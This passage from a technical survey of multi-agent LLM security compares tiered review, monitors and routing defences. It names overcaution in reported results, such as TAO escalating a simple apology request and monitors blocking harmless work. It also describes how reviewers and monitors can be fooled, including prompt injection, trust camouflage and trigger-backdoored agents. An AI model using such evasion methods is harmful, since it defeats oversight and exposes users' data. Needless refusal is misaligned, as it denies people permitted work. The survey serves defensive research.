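The operation score is 0 for reading, 0.3 for a single write, 0.7 for a batch write and 1 for the most severe operations. "Objects" is the number of affected records, scaled between 0 and 1. "Cross-domain" is 1 if the task spans organisational boundaries and 0 if not, and "past failures" is the share of similar tasks that failed in the previous 30 days. Pan and Hou set the weights and the two thresholds, 0.25 and 0.60, using 120 expert-labelled tasks.

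Suppose a manager asks for new opening hours at most of the stores of two brands. This is a batch write (0.7) that affects many records (say 0.8) and crosses domains (1), and similar tasks have failed 10% of the time (0.1):

R = 0.245 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.015 = 0.71

That is above 0.60, and the task fits the description of the Full tier exactly. But the printed rule for choosing a tier is:

- Light, if R is at most 0.25, the task writes nothing and it stays within one scope
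- Standard, if R is at most 0.60 or the task writes anything
- Full otherwise

Because of the "or" in the middle line, every write goes to Standard. Only reading tasks can start in the Full tier, and their score can't exceed 0.65. To start there, a query would have to cross domains, touch a huge number of records and be of a kind that usually fails. The production system can hardly work this way, since 14.9% of its tasks ran in the Full tier and only 8.2% changed tier after they started. Deleting the words about writes from the middle line would make the rule match the description.

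The corrected rule would still have the usual weakness of a weighted sum, which is that low scores on some factors can offset high scores on others. Assuming one domain and no past failures, the request to delete 40,000 old customer files would score 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, even if deletion counted as the most severe operation and the number of files as the maximum. That is just low enough for the Standard tier. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating a company's own agents, avoids this by putting an agent in the high-risk tier if any one dimension of its risk is high. It also gives a multi-agent system the tier of its riskiest agent.

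R measures task risk, whereas Jamshidi's Ω mostly measures threat. None of R's four inputs measures whether anyone is attacking. The unfamiliar supplier's file needs only a reader at first, so it scores close to zero and goes to the Light tier, with no critic. The gateway might still stop the export of the customer table if it rates the export as risky or the employee isn't allowed to make one.

### The 537 production tasks

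Pan and Hou collected 537 tasks from four weeks of ordinary business use and compared AgentRunner with five alternatives.

| System | Tasks completed | Unreviewed risky errors | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no review | 62.4% | 12.8% | $0.042 | 18.5 s |
| Full tier for every task | 85.2% | 0.6% | $0.098 | 42.1 s |
| AgentRunner | 88.9% | 0.5% | $0.041 | 22.4 s |
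| AgentRunner without critic | 79.3% | 6.3% | $0.039 | 20.8 s |
| AgentRunner without verifier | 81.7% | 0.9% | $0.044 | 23.5 s |
| AgentRunner without recovery | 84.5% | 0.5% | $0.040 | 21.9 s |

AgentRunner costs 58% less than full review and takes about half the time. It also costs slightly less than the single agent, although it makes more model calls on many tasks.

The two error rates, 0.5% and 0.6%, differ by about half a task out of 537. Two errors would be 0.4% and three would be 0.6%, so 0.5% doesn't correspond to a whole number of errors. Perhaps Pan and Hou averaged several runs or divided by something other than the number of tasks. Their error rates by tier are 1.2% for Light, 0.3% for Standard and zero for Full. If each rate is a share of the tasks in its tier, the overall rate is about 0.75%, slightly worse than full review. The data therefore don't show whether tiering is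 more or less safe than reviewing everything, and the 95% confidence interval for AgentRunner's rate, 0.1% to 1.2%, is consistent with either.

The gain is about 20 completed tasks. Pan and Hou's explanation is that needless review caused timeouts and interrupted users. If the two systems had handled separate samples of tasks, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 14. Both systems ran on the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise, but Pan and Hou don't report a test of this difference.

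The Light tier had the highest error rate, and it may have handled tasks that belonged in other tiers. It ran 54.7% of tasks, but only 40.2% of the 537 tasks were information queries. If both figures describe the same tasks, at least one in seven of all tasks ran in the Light tier, without a critic, despite not being an information query. These were most likely writes. Similarly, bulk and cross-domain tasks made up 30% of the total, but the Full tier ran only half that many tasks.

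Removing the critic has the largest effect, raising the error rate from 0.5% to 6.3%. The error rate counts risky operations that ran without review, so part of this increase follows by definition from removing the reviewer. The drop in completed tasks, from 88.9% to 79.3%, is better evidence that the critic helps. The verifier also seems useful, since without it 15.1% of the tasks that workers marked as complete were incomplete.

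The recovery agent repaired about two thirds of the 48 tasks it worked on. According to the text, a risky repair has to go back to the critic, but the printed algorithm sends every repaired plan straight to the gateway. This is a bad time to skip the review, because a repair often starts from data that is already half-changed.

### Escalation in a medical team

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents TAO, a team of agents that judges whether medical requests are safe to act on. One agent decides which kinds of expertise a case needs, and another places the experts in up to three tiers, modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. Tier 1 has up to three agents, Tier 2 up to two and Tier 3 only one.

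Each agent gives a risk level, its confidence, its reasons and a yes or no on whether to escalate. A single yes escalates the case to the next tier, as does a group decision by the current tier. The next tier can refuse the case, but Tier 2 accepted 85.0% of escalations and Tier 3 accepted 70.1%. A final agent then reads all the opinions and writes the assessment.

In one example, a physician who has prescribed the wrong drugs to a dialysis patient asks for a 50-word text message apologising to her. A pharmacist agent in Tier 1 rates the risk as high and escalates. Tier 2 agrees, and the final assessment raises the rating to critical. It recommends investigating the error at once, reporting it to regulators and consulting a lawyer, which may be sound advice but is not the apology the physician requested.

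The researchers compared TAO with ten other methods. One came from an overlapping group: Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *MDAgents*, had built a system that picks medical agents according to how hard a question is. These are some of the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where higher is better:

| System | Appropriate answers to risky medical prompts | Health safety questions | Ethical choices in triage | Resistance to harmful image-and-text requests |
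|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 48.5% | 90.8% | 53.2% | 84.7% |
| Debate among five agents | 60.6% | 86.0% | 55.5% | 87.4% |
| MDAgents | 53.3% | 88.2% | 53.8% | 79.1% |
| TAO | 64.6% | 92.0% | 62.0% | 90.3% |

TAO comes first in every column, but some of its leads are small. On triage, it beat the best rival by 4.9 points, or about three of the 62 scenarios in the full collection. On the health safety questions, it led by 0.7 points, well within the variation between runs.

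A fifth benchmark, MedSafetyBench, is harder to interpret because its score is described in the text as a measure of harmfulness, on which lower is safer, but higher scores count as better in the tables. TAO scored 4.85 out of 5, the highest of any system in that comparison, which would make it the least safe under the text's description. The researchers presumably reversed the scale.

They also used MedSafetyBench to find out which tier mattered most. Removing the three agents in Tier 1 reduced safety the most, and removing the one agent in Tier 3 reduced it the least. The comparison isn't quite fair, because removing three agents should have a larger effect than removing one, but two other results also suggest that Tier 1 matters most. When every agent had the same tier's role, the Tier 1 role did best and the Tier 3 role did worst, although the mixed arrangement beat all three by over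 3.2%. And a team with its strongest model in Tier 1 and its weakest in Tier 3 was nearly as safe as a team with the strongest model in every tier, while the reverse order was clearly less safe.

The likely reason is that a case Tier 1 wrongly passes never reaches a specialist. A designer who saves the best model for the final review uses it on the fewest cases. AgentRunner's orchestrator can cause the same problem, since a task it wrongly puts in the Light tier may never reach the critic.

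Kim and colleagues also added hostile agents to TAO, instructed to understate risks, justify doing little and avoid escalating. TAO's safety score fell as the share of hostile agents grew, but stayed above those of MDAgents and MedAgents, another medical agent team. They show this only in a graph, without exact figures. The escalation rule probably helps, because one honest agent can ask to escalate a case even if the other agents disagree, though a hostile agent in the tier above can still refuse the request.

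TAO's agents can't send, delete or pay for anything, so a hostile one could only give bad advice. The test shows that layers of reviewers can tolerate some bad reviewers, but it didn't cover hostile agents with tools.

In a small comparison on Gemini 2.0 Flash, all this review made TAO about six times as expensive as a single call and increased the average time from 3.6 to 19 seconds. TAO can also refer a case to a human. It tended to do this when its agents were confident but rated the risk as high or critical, so risk seems to have influenced referrals more than uncertainty did. In a trial on 20 triage cases, feedback from doctors raised TAO's number of correct answers from 8 to 12.

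### Bigger teams for harder questions

Difficulty is another common reason to add agents. MDAgents grades each medical question as low, moderate or high complexity. A single clinician agent answers the low-complexity questions, a group of specialists discusses the moderate ones, and several teams work in sequence on the most complex, each writing a report for the next. *Difficulty-Aware Agentic Orchestration for Query-Specific Multi-Agent Workflows* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach outside medicine. The system predicts how hard a query is, builds a simpler or more complex workflow to match, and revises its estimates based on whether the workflow succeeded.

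In Kim and colleagues' test of MDAgents, matching the configuration to the question beat using the same one throughout. On text questions, the adaptive system was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the single clinician, 71.6% for the group of specialists and 65.8% for the sequence of teams when each handled every question.

The largest set-up was therefore barely better than one agent, but the adaptive system still sent it 64% of these questions and sent the other 36% to smaller set-ups. If the largest set-up does equally well on a given question in both tests, it must have been wrong on at least 43% of the questions that went to smaller set-ups when it had to answer everything, even if the smaller set-ups answered all of them correctly. Apparently, too many agents can get a question wrong that a smaller group would get right. The tests used only 50 questions from each dataset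 and the old GPT-4, so the exact figures don't mean much now.

More recent evidence casts doubt on using difficulty as the signal. Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, tested five models on programming, chess and mathematics. They compared single calls with three methods that make several calls: a model revising its own answer, a model choosing the best of three attempts, and two copies debating before a judge. They gave every method the same maximum budget for tuning its prompts, because elaborate systems often look better only when they have been tuned more than simple ones.

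The best average gain over a single call was 4.6 percentage points, and the methods used roughly two to four times as many tokens (the units of text that operators pay for). The gains didn't grow with difficulty. Self-revision added 10.4 points on the second-hardest quarter of the programming problems but only 2.0 on the hardest. The gains depended more on the model than on difficulty. For one model, choosing among three attempts raised the programming score by 18 points, while debate lowered the mathematics score by 9.5.

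Leins and colleagues point out that even when one call will probably fail, a larger workflow may fail too. They also cite a 2026 study led by MDAgents' first author, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, which found that teams help less once a single agent is good enough.

Difficulty and risk are also different things. Deleting 40,000 files is easy but risky, and even an extremely hard chess puzzle can be harmless. In the table of medical results above, MDAgents did worse than a single model on two of the four safety tests, so we can't assume a policy that chooses teams for accuracy will also choose safe teams.

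### A fixed panel with changing instructions

In *Adversarial-Test-Driven Multi-Agent LLM Defense*, Qu, He and colleagues (2026) use the same three agents to examine every answer that a protected model produces. The team doesn't change with the threat, although the paper calls its framework "self-evolving". One agent infers the intention behind the answer, another reconstructs what the user probably asked, and a judge decides whether to let the answer through.

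Only the panel's instructions change, and only between rounds of testing. An attacking agent writes new jailbreaks, the panel tries to stop the harmful answers that result, and an optimising agent rewrites the panel's instructions in response to its failures. Qu and colleagues leave the idea of calling the full panel only for uncertain cases to future work.

The check let through the same share of attacks whether it used a single judge, a judge working in two steps or the full panel: 8.3% with GPT-3.5 and 16.7% with GPT-4.1. With GPT-3.5, the panel cut false alarms from 41.7% to 8.3%, but with GPT-4.1 it raised them from 16.7% to 25.0%. The confidence intervals imply that each percentage is based on only about 12 cases, so the change with GPT-4.1 is one case. A test this small could also easily miss an improvement in the share of attacks caught.

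### Agents that act and agents that check

AgentRunner and Jamshidi's proposal mostly add and remove different kinds of agent, so they conflict less than they seem to. Acting agents can change something outside the conversation or write a plan that the system will carry out, while checking agents can only stop or delay what acting agents propose.

Adding an agent can raise or lower the risk that an attack succeeds, depending on the agent's role. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of fooling any agent that can send email. Adding a second such agent raises the risk to 19% if the two fail independently. If the second agent is instead a reviewer that must approve each message and misses 20% of the bad ones, the risk falls to 2%. Another independent reviewer with the same miss rate would cut it to 0.4%.

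This fits the earlier experiments, in which the specialists that made Hagag and colleagues' teams more dangerous could all click, type or write code. AgentRunner's critic and verifier have no tools. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that a wrong recommendation matters more when an agent may act on it than when the agent only displays it.

An agent's name and tools aren't enough to tell which kind it is. AgentRunner's recovery agent can't call any tools, but if the gateway runs its repaired plans without another review, it is an acting agent in practice. The orchestrator has no tools either, but it decides whether the critic takes part, so anyone who manipulates it into choosing the Light tier removes a reviewer.

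Even the critic can do more than veto. When it asks for a revision, its comments go back to the worker, so if it repeats a planted instruction, that instruction could reach the agent with the plan. A designer can prevent this by limiting the critic to a few fixed verdicts. The worker will then have less guidance when it revises, so the limit may be worthwhile only when the threat is high.

Pan and Hou report that their critic wrongly objects 5–8% of the time. When any one of several reviewers can veto a plan, their combined false-alarm rate can approach the sum of their individual rates, as it can with detectors. This is a good reason not to add reviewers to every task.

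### Choosing by threat and by task risk

A designer can therefore use the threat level to decide how many agents may act and what they can access, and separately use the task risk to decide how much checking an action needs.

| Threat | Task risk | Example | Agents that act | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Summarise a statistics office's report | As many as improve the answer, which may be one | None, or one agent that checks the figures |
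| Low | High | Delete 40,000 customer files from before 2019 | One, able to delete only the files on an approved list | A trial run, a critic that compares the list with the request, and a person's approval |
| High | Low | Summarise an unfamiliar supplier's file | One reader with access to that file only | One agent that accepts or rejects the summary |
| High | High | Change a supplier's bank details, as an emailed file asks | One reader without tools. After approval, one agent that can edit only that record | A reviewer that sees only the proposed change, and a person who phones the supplier on a number already on record |

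The broad team from the original proposal is optional for the summary of the statistics office's report. Leins and colleagues' results suggest starting with one good agent and adding others only if they measurably help with that model.

The bulk deletion shows a limit of AgentRunner's tiers. The Full tier adds a verifier and a recovery agent to Standard, and both work after the gateway has acted. They are useful when someone can undo the damage, but nobody can undo a permanent deletion, so all the important checks have to happen before the gateway acts. AgentRunner's gateway supports trial runs, which let the critic see what a plan would do before it runs for real.

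The two policies fit together best in the bank details case. The combined configuration has fewer acting agents than the broad team and more checks than Jamshidi's small one. It is also the slowest and most annoying configuration for the user. A company can tolerate that for a few changes of bank details a month, but not for every attachment.

Keeping the two scores separate also limits the harm from a wrong threat estimate. Detectors miss many planted instructions, so some hostile files will get a low threat score. But exporting the customer table to an outside address is a high-risk action no matter who requests it. If the gateway requires a review for that action even when the threat score is low, the attacker has to fool the detector, the acting agent and the reviewer.

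### When reviewers read the attack too

One weakness of adding reviewers is that they are also language models, so hostile text can fool them. Qu and colleagues report that a panel with fixed instructions let through advice on cracking software because the answer presented it as "general information", and tips for a cyberbullying campaign for much the same reason. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that TAO's reviewers may make the same mistakes as each other, especially if they run on the same model.

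A reviewer reduces risk less when it shares the mail agent's weaknesses. If it misses 60% of the attacks that fooled the mail agent, instead of 20%, the risk is 6% rather than 2%. Adding a second reviewer that always makes the same mistakes as the first leaves the risk at 6%. Using a different model for the reviewer should help somewhat, although models from different developers also share errors.

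A fooled reviewer is still less dangerous than a fooled mail agent. If the reviewer can only approve or reject, the worst it can do to the customer table is approve an export that would have gone ahead without it. An attacker could also try to make it reject everything, which would disrupt work without leaking data. This argument fails if people drop other safeguards because they trust the reviewer.

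AgentRunner downgrades a critic's objection to an unenforced warning if the critic's stated confidence is below 0.6. This is a reasonable way to reduce false alarms when the concern is honest mistakes, but it could be dangerous under attack. Planted text would only have to lower the critic's confidence below 0.6, without getting it to judge the plan safe. When the threat score is high, an uncertain objection should hold the action until a person reviews it.

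A better protection is to keep the hostile text away from the reviewer. A reviewer that is given only the employee's words, "please deal with this", and the proposed action, "send the customer table to this outside address", has enough information to reject the action. Because the reviewer never receives the supplier's file, the planted line can reach it only through the wording of the proposed action. The gateway can restrict that wording to fixed fields such as the recipient and the attachment.

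This reviewer doesn't see the original file, so it can't notice if the reader agent miscopies a digit of the new bank account number. A reviewer needs the full context to catch such mistakes, but the more of it a reviewer sees, the more exposed it is to planted instructions. The bank details therefore probably need approval from both kinds of reviewer.

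## Keeping the choice right as the task unfolds and users adapt

The threat score and the task risk both come from what the system knows before any agent starts work, and that information can soon be out of date. In the freight-price example, the request looked harmless, so the system gave it the broad team. Suppose the web searcher, while looking for last year's edition, opens a page with a planted instruction to email out the customer table. The employee's request is still harmless, but the team includes a database agent and a mail agent that it should no longer have.

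In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) estimated how much a single early decision can achieve against attacks that arrive in tool outputs. They used AgentDojo to study safety routers, which send each request to one of several models. Even a perfect router that commits before the attack arrives would reduce harm by at most two percentage points, partly because attacks almost never worked on the best model in the pool, which left little harm to prevent. The router could also choose only a model, not which agents to include. Leaving out the mail agent protects against a planted instruction that nobody has seen yet, so the first choice of team still matters, but the system has to be able to revise it.

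### When to reassess, and what to change

| Moment | What is new | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads outside text | The text may contain instructions | Clean the text, or keep it with an agent that has no tools |
| An agent proposes a tool call | The exact action and its target | Remove the tool, or send the call to a reviewer |
| The work spreads to more records or systems than the user mentioned | The possible damage has grown | Add a check, or ask the user |
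| Agents disagree | At least one is wrong, and an attack may have fooled it | Hold all actions and ask a fresh agent that hasn't read the suspect text |
| A check confirms an attack | The team may already be compromised | Stop, keep the logs and call a person |

The proposed tool call is probably the most useful of these moments. A sentence on a web page can be harder to interpret than a call that would send the customer table to an outside address. Checking the call is also the last chance to prevent the damage. Disagreement among agents is weaker evidence, because honest agents often disagree and planted text may fool all of them in the same way.

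Shrinking a team halfway through a task is harder than starting with a small one. Disconnecting the web searcher doesn't remove what it has already sent to the orchestrator, so the system may also need to replace the orchestrator with a new agent that receives only clean notes. Removing an agent can also leave its work half done, and the data will be inconsistent if the database agent has updated only 200 of 400 records. Removing the mail tool is simpler and prevents the worst outcome.

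### Checking a message before it spreads

BlindGuard disconnects an agent after its output looks abnormal, when the agent may already have leaked information. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each message before the recipient gets it.

SAIGuard represents every agent as a list of numbers that encodes its role, memory, tools and history. It adds the new message to the recipient's numbers, then uses a small neural network to approximate how the effects would spread over several rounds of conversation. A second network, trained only on harmless runs, tries to reconstruct the result. It reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests an attack. The threshold is

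median error + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

where the errors come from harmless runs and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is their typical distance from the median. SAIGuard applies one threshold to each agent and another to the team as a whole. It blocks a suspicious message from outside. If someone has altered a message between two agents, it deletes the message and asks the sender to write it again.

Shi and colleagues tested teams of eight agents running GPT-4o-mini and averaged the results over four topologies. XG-Guard, like BlindGuard, acts on agents after they respond. The middle four columns show attack success rates.

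| Defence | Prompt injection | Tool attacks | Poisoned memory | Altered messages | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 54.1% | 51.2% | 14.0% | 63.8% |
| BlindGuard | 12.5% | 28.1% | 39.8% | 0.8% | 76.1% |
| XG-Guard | 9.1% | 17.5% | 39.0% | 0.5% | 80.1% |
| SAIGuard | 8.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 89.8% |

On average, SAIGuard cut the attack success rate from 34.6% to 5.4%, while XG-Guard cut it to 16.5%. Most of SAIGuard's lead comes from memory-poisoning attacks, and it is barely ahead on prompt injection.

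The simulation may matter less than the name suggests. Without it, the detector's F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%. To justify simulating the whole team, Shi and colleagues cite a pilot in which an attack changed no agent's state by more than 3% but changed the combined state by 52%. That gap depends heavily on how one combines the states. With a simple average, changes of 3% could produce a change of 52% only if the agents' normal states almost cancelled each other out.

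Asking the sender to rewrite a message also works only if the sender has not been compromised. A web searcher compromised by a planted instruction may repeat that instruction in the new message. SAIGuard covers only text, so an instruction hidden in an image could get past it.

### Turning a warning into a change of course

A warning leaves open what the agent should do next. *HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with three modules around a working agent. The trigger checks each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or passes it to the monitor, a language model that judges the action in context. The feedback module then gives the agent guidance or cleans up what it has read, so that it can finish the task safely.

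A separate agent tunes the modules. It first tries changing one module at a time and writes a guide to what helped. It then revises the modules for up to ten rounds and keeps the version with the highest "safe success", the share of tasks in which the attack fails and the user's task gets done.

| Benchmark | Where the attack enters | Safe success, no defence | Safe success, HARDE |
|---|---|---|---|
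| SHADE-Arena | The agent's standing instructions | 16.1% | 50.0% |
| AgentDyn | Tool outputs | 81.6% | 93.5% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Feedback from the environment | 62.7% | 76.4% |

SHADE-Arena has only 17 cases, three of which were used for tuning, so its figures are rough, but they show how much caution can reduce task completion. A simple monitor that checked every step stopped every attack, but its safe success was at most 28%. Since no attack succeeded, this means the system completed at most 28% of users' tasks, compared with 42% with no defence.

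Removing HARDE's feedback module cut safe success on SHADE-Arena from 50.0% to 15.4%, slightly below the rate with no defence. Removing the trigger cut it to 35.7%. In the freight-price example, useful feedback to the team would be to ignore the web page and carry on with the official report. The employee would still get a summary, but without the comparison to last year.

The monitor's ability matters too. When the researchers replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the simple monitor's safe success on AgentDyn fell by more than 78%, largely because it blocked harmless actions. HARDE still came first on all three benchmarks with the smaller model, but only after the researchers tuned it for that model. An operator who changes the monitor's model should expect to tune the modules again.

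### Harm spread over several requests

Some attacks are spread across several requests, none of which looks suspicious on its own. An employee could ask for a list of customers and, several requests later, ask the assistant to email "the notes from earlier" to a private address. Checking each request separately would reveal little evidence of the attack.

*A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores the whole session before each tool call, much as a bank judges a card payment in light of earlier ones. Its 42 features include whether an email recipient is new, how many of the last three steps used a risky tool, and how many steps separate reading a sensitive file from sending something outside. The system allows the action if the score is low and blocks it if the score is high. For scores in between, it can disable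 powerful tools, ask the user to confirm or apply a stricter audit. This is close to a threat-adaptive policy that updates throughout the task.

On simulated sessions, the detector stopped 92% of attacks. A detector that read the last three turns stopped 77%, and one that read only the current turn stopped 15%. The researchers attribute the 15% to their test data, in which they deliberately spread the signs of attack over several turns. A basic keyword filter still stopped 68%, partly because it spotted the names of sensitive files.

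Computing the score takes 4.6 milliseconds, which is fast enough, but false alarms could be a problem. About 90% of the detector's flags were correct on a test set in which half the sessions were hostile. If half the scored moments were also hostile, the false-alarm rate was about 7%. At that rate, only 8% of flags would be correct if 1% of moments were hostile. The middle response therefore seems much more useful than the block.

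*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReDiR, a method that changes how a model picks its next action. A model may refuse a harmful task stated openly but carry it out in pieces. ReDiR records the model's refusal of the openly stated task, then trains an add-on to elicit the same refusal when the task is split up across a conversation. Before every action, the add-on condenses the conversation so far into eight short vectors, which the model receives along with the text.

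On three small open models, attacks spread over several turns succeeded 48–66% of the time without a defence and 0–8% with ReDiR. The rate was 20–34% with the best rival, MAGE, which keeps a separate memory of safety-relevant events. Although trained only on file-handling tasks, ReDiR also worked with web, database and other tools.

ReDiR did much less against instructions planted in tool outputs. With Qwen3.5-9B on AgentDojo, it reduced attack success from 20.7% to 13.1%, while MAGE reduced it to 1.2%. But MAGE also lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 83.5% to 69.1%, whereas ReDiR raised it to 88.7%. A system that faces both kinds of attack would need both kinds of defence, or a threat estimate good enough to choose between them. ReDiR also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

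### When attackers can try again

A determined user will reword a failed attack. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured the effect of this in 21 scenarios, such as a vendor assessment in which the attacker controls one answer. An attacking model had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies and whether each attempt had worked, while the defender started afresh each round.

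| Defender | Attacks successful in round 1 | Attacks successful within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The attackers' success was still rising at round 15. Learning from failures seems to matter more than the number of attempts. In a separate test on three scenarios, two attackers each had 15 tries in 36 contests. The one that remembered its earlier attempts succeeded in 13 contests, and the one without that memory succeeded in none. The defenders had no tools, so these figures measure forbidden outputs, not completed thefts.

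The formula for setting a threshold should therefore use the attacker's success rate over a series of attempts. A team that resists 99% of single attacks could look safe enough for a user with a low threat score but still be a poor choice for a user who keeps trying.

Memory also helps the defender. In another test, letting the defender remember the conversation reduced attack success from 57.4% to 31.5%. A user can get around this by opening a new conversation, so the system should record failed attempts by account. It should record failed attempts that use planted instructions by the sender or website the instructions came from. Outsiders who plant instructions usually get less feedback than users do, unless the assistant replies to them.

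Successful attacks worked again on the same model in 67.2% of replays, but on a different model in only 11.8%. If a wording gets one user the broad team, it may therefore work for anyone they share it with. The low average rate across models supports running a reviewer on a different model from the agent it checks, though transfer was very uneven. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

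Changing the instructions can help against particular attacks. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling defenders to distrust later additions that contradict the main document, which cut the attack success rate across six scenarios from 40.7% to 25.9%. With the added paragraph, no attacks succeeded in two scenarios involving false authority, but it made no difference in one about leaking a secret.

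An attacker who knows which model is running can also weaken defences that wait for that model to notice an attack. Bhatti and Vaddina found that such an attacker could choose wordings that lowered GPT-5.4's recognition of planted instructions by 19.6 percentage points. No other model's recognition fell. In their simulations of systems that switch to a fallback model, the same attack raised harm with some fallbacks and lowered it with others. An operator therefore has to test what happens after a model raises the alarm, as well as how often it does so.

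### Queries that look safer than they are

Users can also target the software that picks the team. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined routers that choose between a strong model and a weaker, cheaper one in *RerouteGuard*. Users can change which model answers by adding text that makes a query look simpler or more complex. The choice matters for safety because the weaker model failed on 76% of 250 harmful prompts, while the stronger one failed on 10.4%.

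Their detector pairs each new query with several ordinary ones. A small model judges whether the two queries in each pair are of the same kind, and the majority of these judgments decides the result. The detector caught over 99% of existing attacks of this type and flagged under 2.5% of ordinary queries on average. Those attacks weren't written to evade this detector, so it could do worse against attackers who study it.

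Reviewing every export of customer data, whatever the threat score, also limits what a user gains by fooling the scorer.

Retraining creates a slower problem. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that a router trained on the results of its own decisions can reinforce its mistakes, and that an attacker could exploit this by feeding it chosen queries. In a threat-adaptive system, an unnoticed attack will look like a harmless query in the logs, and training on those logs would teach the estimator to give similar attacks low scores. A person should therefore check a random sample of the low-scoring queries before each retraining.

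### Deliberate false alarms

Attackers may want the score to go up instead. In one threat that Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker intercepts harmless queries and adds text that sends them to the weaker model, so that the victim gets worse answers.

An attacker probably wouldn't need to intercept anything to do this to the office assistant. A competitor could email files full of suspicious phrases, and each one would send the employee's work to the conservative team. The damage would be worse if the system restricted the whole account or carried the high score over to later tasks. The restriction should therefore apply only to work that uses the suspicious file, and the file should count against its sender rather than the employee who forwarded it.

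Repeated jailbreak attempts are different, because the user wrote them. Restricting the account makes sense there, provided that somebody else isn't using it.

### Agents that earn trust and then misuse it

In systems that accept agents from outside developers, the selector often relies on each agent's description of itself, where a malicious developer can insert instructions to the selector. *Linguistic Firewall* (Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) presents ANTAP, a selector that never reads these descriptions. It gives every agent the same 1,000 test questions and scores each response +1 if the answer is correct and the agent used no tools without authorisation, and −1 otherwise. It then fits a linear formula to these scores to predict how well each agent will handle a query based on the query's meaning, and picks the agent with the highest prediction.

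Given four honest agents and one malicious one, a selector that read agents' descriptions chose the malicious agent for 75.3% of queries, while ANTAP chose it for 0.2%. This was an easy case, because the malicious agent had failed every test question and its description was the only reason to choose it.

The researchers also tested agents that behave well until a query contains a particular trigger. The description-reading selector chose these agents for 73–79% of the queries containing the trigger, while ANTAP chose them for 0.3–2.4%. But half of ANTAP's test questions contained the trigger, so the agents had already misbehaved during testing. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately include it in the test questions.

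ANTAP was much less effective when the query itself was harmful. Even without optimised wording, it sent about 55% of harmful requests to an agent that complied, according to the paper's table (the text gives about 65%). Optimising the wording raised this to at most 63%, a smaller rise than for a competing method that also avoids descriptions, which went from 64% to over 86%.

Trust scores based on past work have a similar weakness, since an agent can behave well until it is trusted and then cause harm. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) calls this "trust camouflage" and proposes both checking every message and keeping a record of each agent. That is better than relying on the record alone, because one harmful message can do damage before the record changes.

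*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) compares ways to set trust in agents. One method gives each agent ten warm-up questions and fixes its trust score at the square of its accuracy. An agent with 80% accuracy gets 0.64, and one that answers all ten correctly keeps a score of 1 whatever it does later. Another method also updates trust on a random 20% of later questions. Agents can't tell which questions count, but a single harmful act still has an 80% chance of going unchecked. Random checks can catch persistent bad behaviour, but rare and serious actions, such as exporting records, need a check every time.

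The scores are only as reliable as the judge that assigns them. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced their judge with a much weaker model, accuracy on school maths fell by 54% for the best-performing agents. They also saw hostile agents switch to the correct answer late in a discussion, possibly to hide after misleading the others. A system that grades only final answers would reward them for this.

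Nguyen and colleagues describe how a hostile agent with a low reputation can plant instructions in data that a high-reputation agent then uses, so the result carries the second agent's reputation. Trust in a text should therefore depend on where its contents came from as well as on who passed it on.

### Making it harder to lower the guard than to raise it

Restricting the team by mistake usually just slows the task, while loosening restrictions by mistake can lead to the loss of the customer table. Attackers also write much of the text that the system reads, and they can always make it reassuring. So it makes sense to let any credible warning restrict the team, but to lift the restriction only on evidence that the attacker can't supply. For example, the system should give a lot of weight to a call to the supplier on a number already on record, and none to a line in the supplier's file that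 describes it as approved. AgentRunner similarly moves running tasks only to stricter tiers.

False alarms cause more work and delay as tasks get longer. Suppose each step of a harmless task has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, and only a person can lift a restriction. Over 20 steps, about 18% of harmless tasks will be restricted at some point. If each release takes two minutes, 10,000 such tasks require about 61 hours of work, plus the time users spend waiting. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, the work takes under seven hours.

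Narrow restrictions and releases reduce this problem. The system can block outgoing mail while the reading and writing agents continue, so many users will never need the block lifted. Those who do can approve one message to one address without restoring the mail tool for the rest of the task. The system could also drop the suspicious web page and restart the affected agents from notes written before they opened it. This removes the reason for the restriction without anyone having to judge whether the page is safe, though the agents have to repeat some work.

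## Designing a test of a threat-adaptive policy

A threat-adaptive policy can perform no better than one fixed team, even if it combines a decent detector, two configurations that did well under attack and a sensible threshold. To find out whether it does better, an operator has to test the whole policy. The steps below are in the order an operator would take them, because early choices about what counts as harm and which queries to include can change which policy performs best.

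### Fixing the harm and finding a judge

The operator should write down what counts as harm before running any tests. For the office assistant, it might be emailing the customer table to an address outside the firm. A program can check for this by searching the outgoing mail after each run, regardless of what the agents report.

The test needs a measure of success that comes from outside the system. The policy chooses teams that do well on its own threat, trust and risk scores, so those scores can improve even if just as many attacks succeed.

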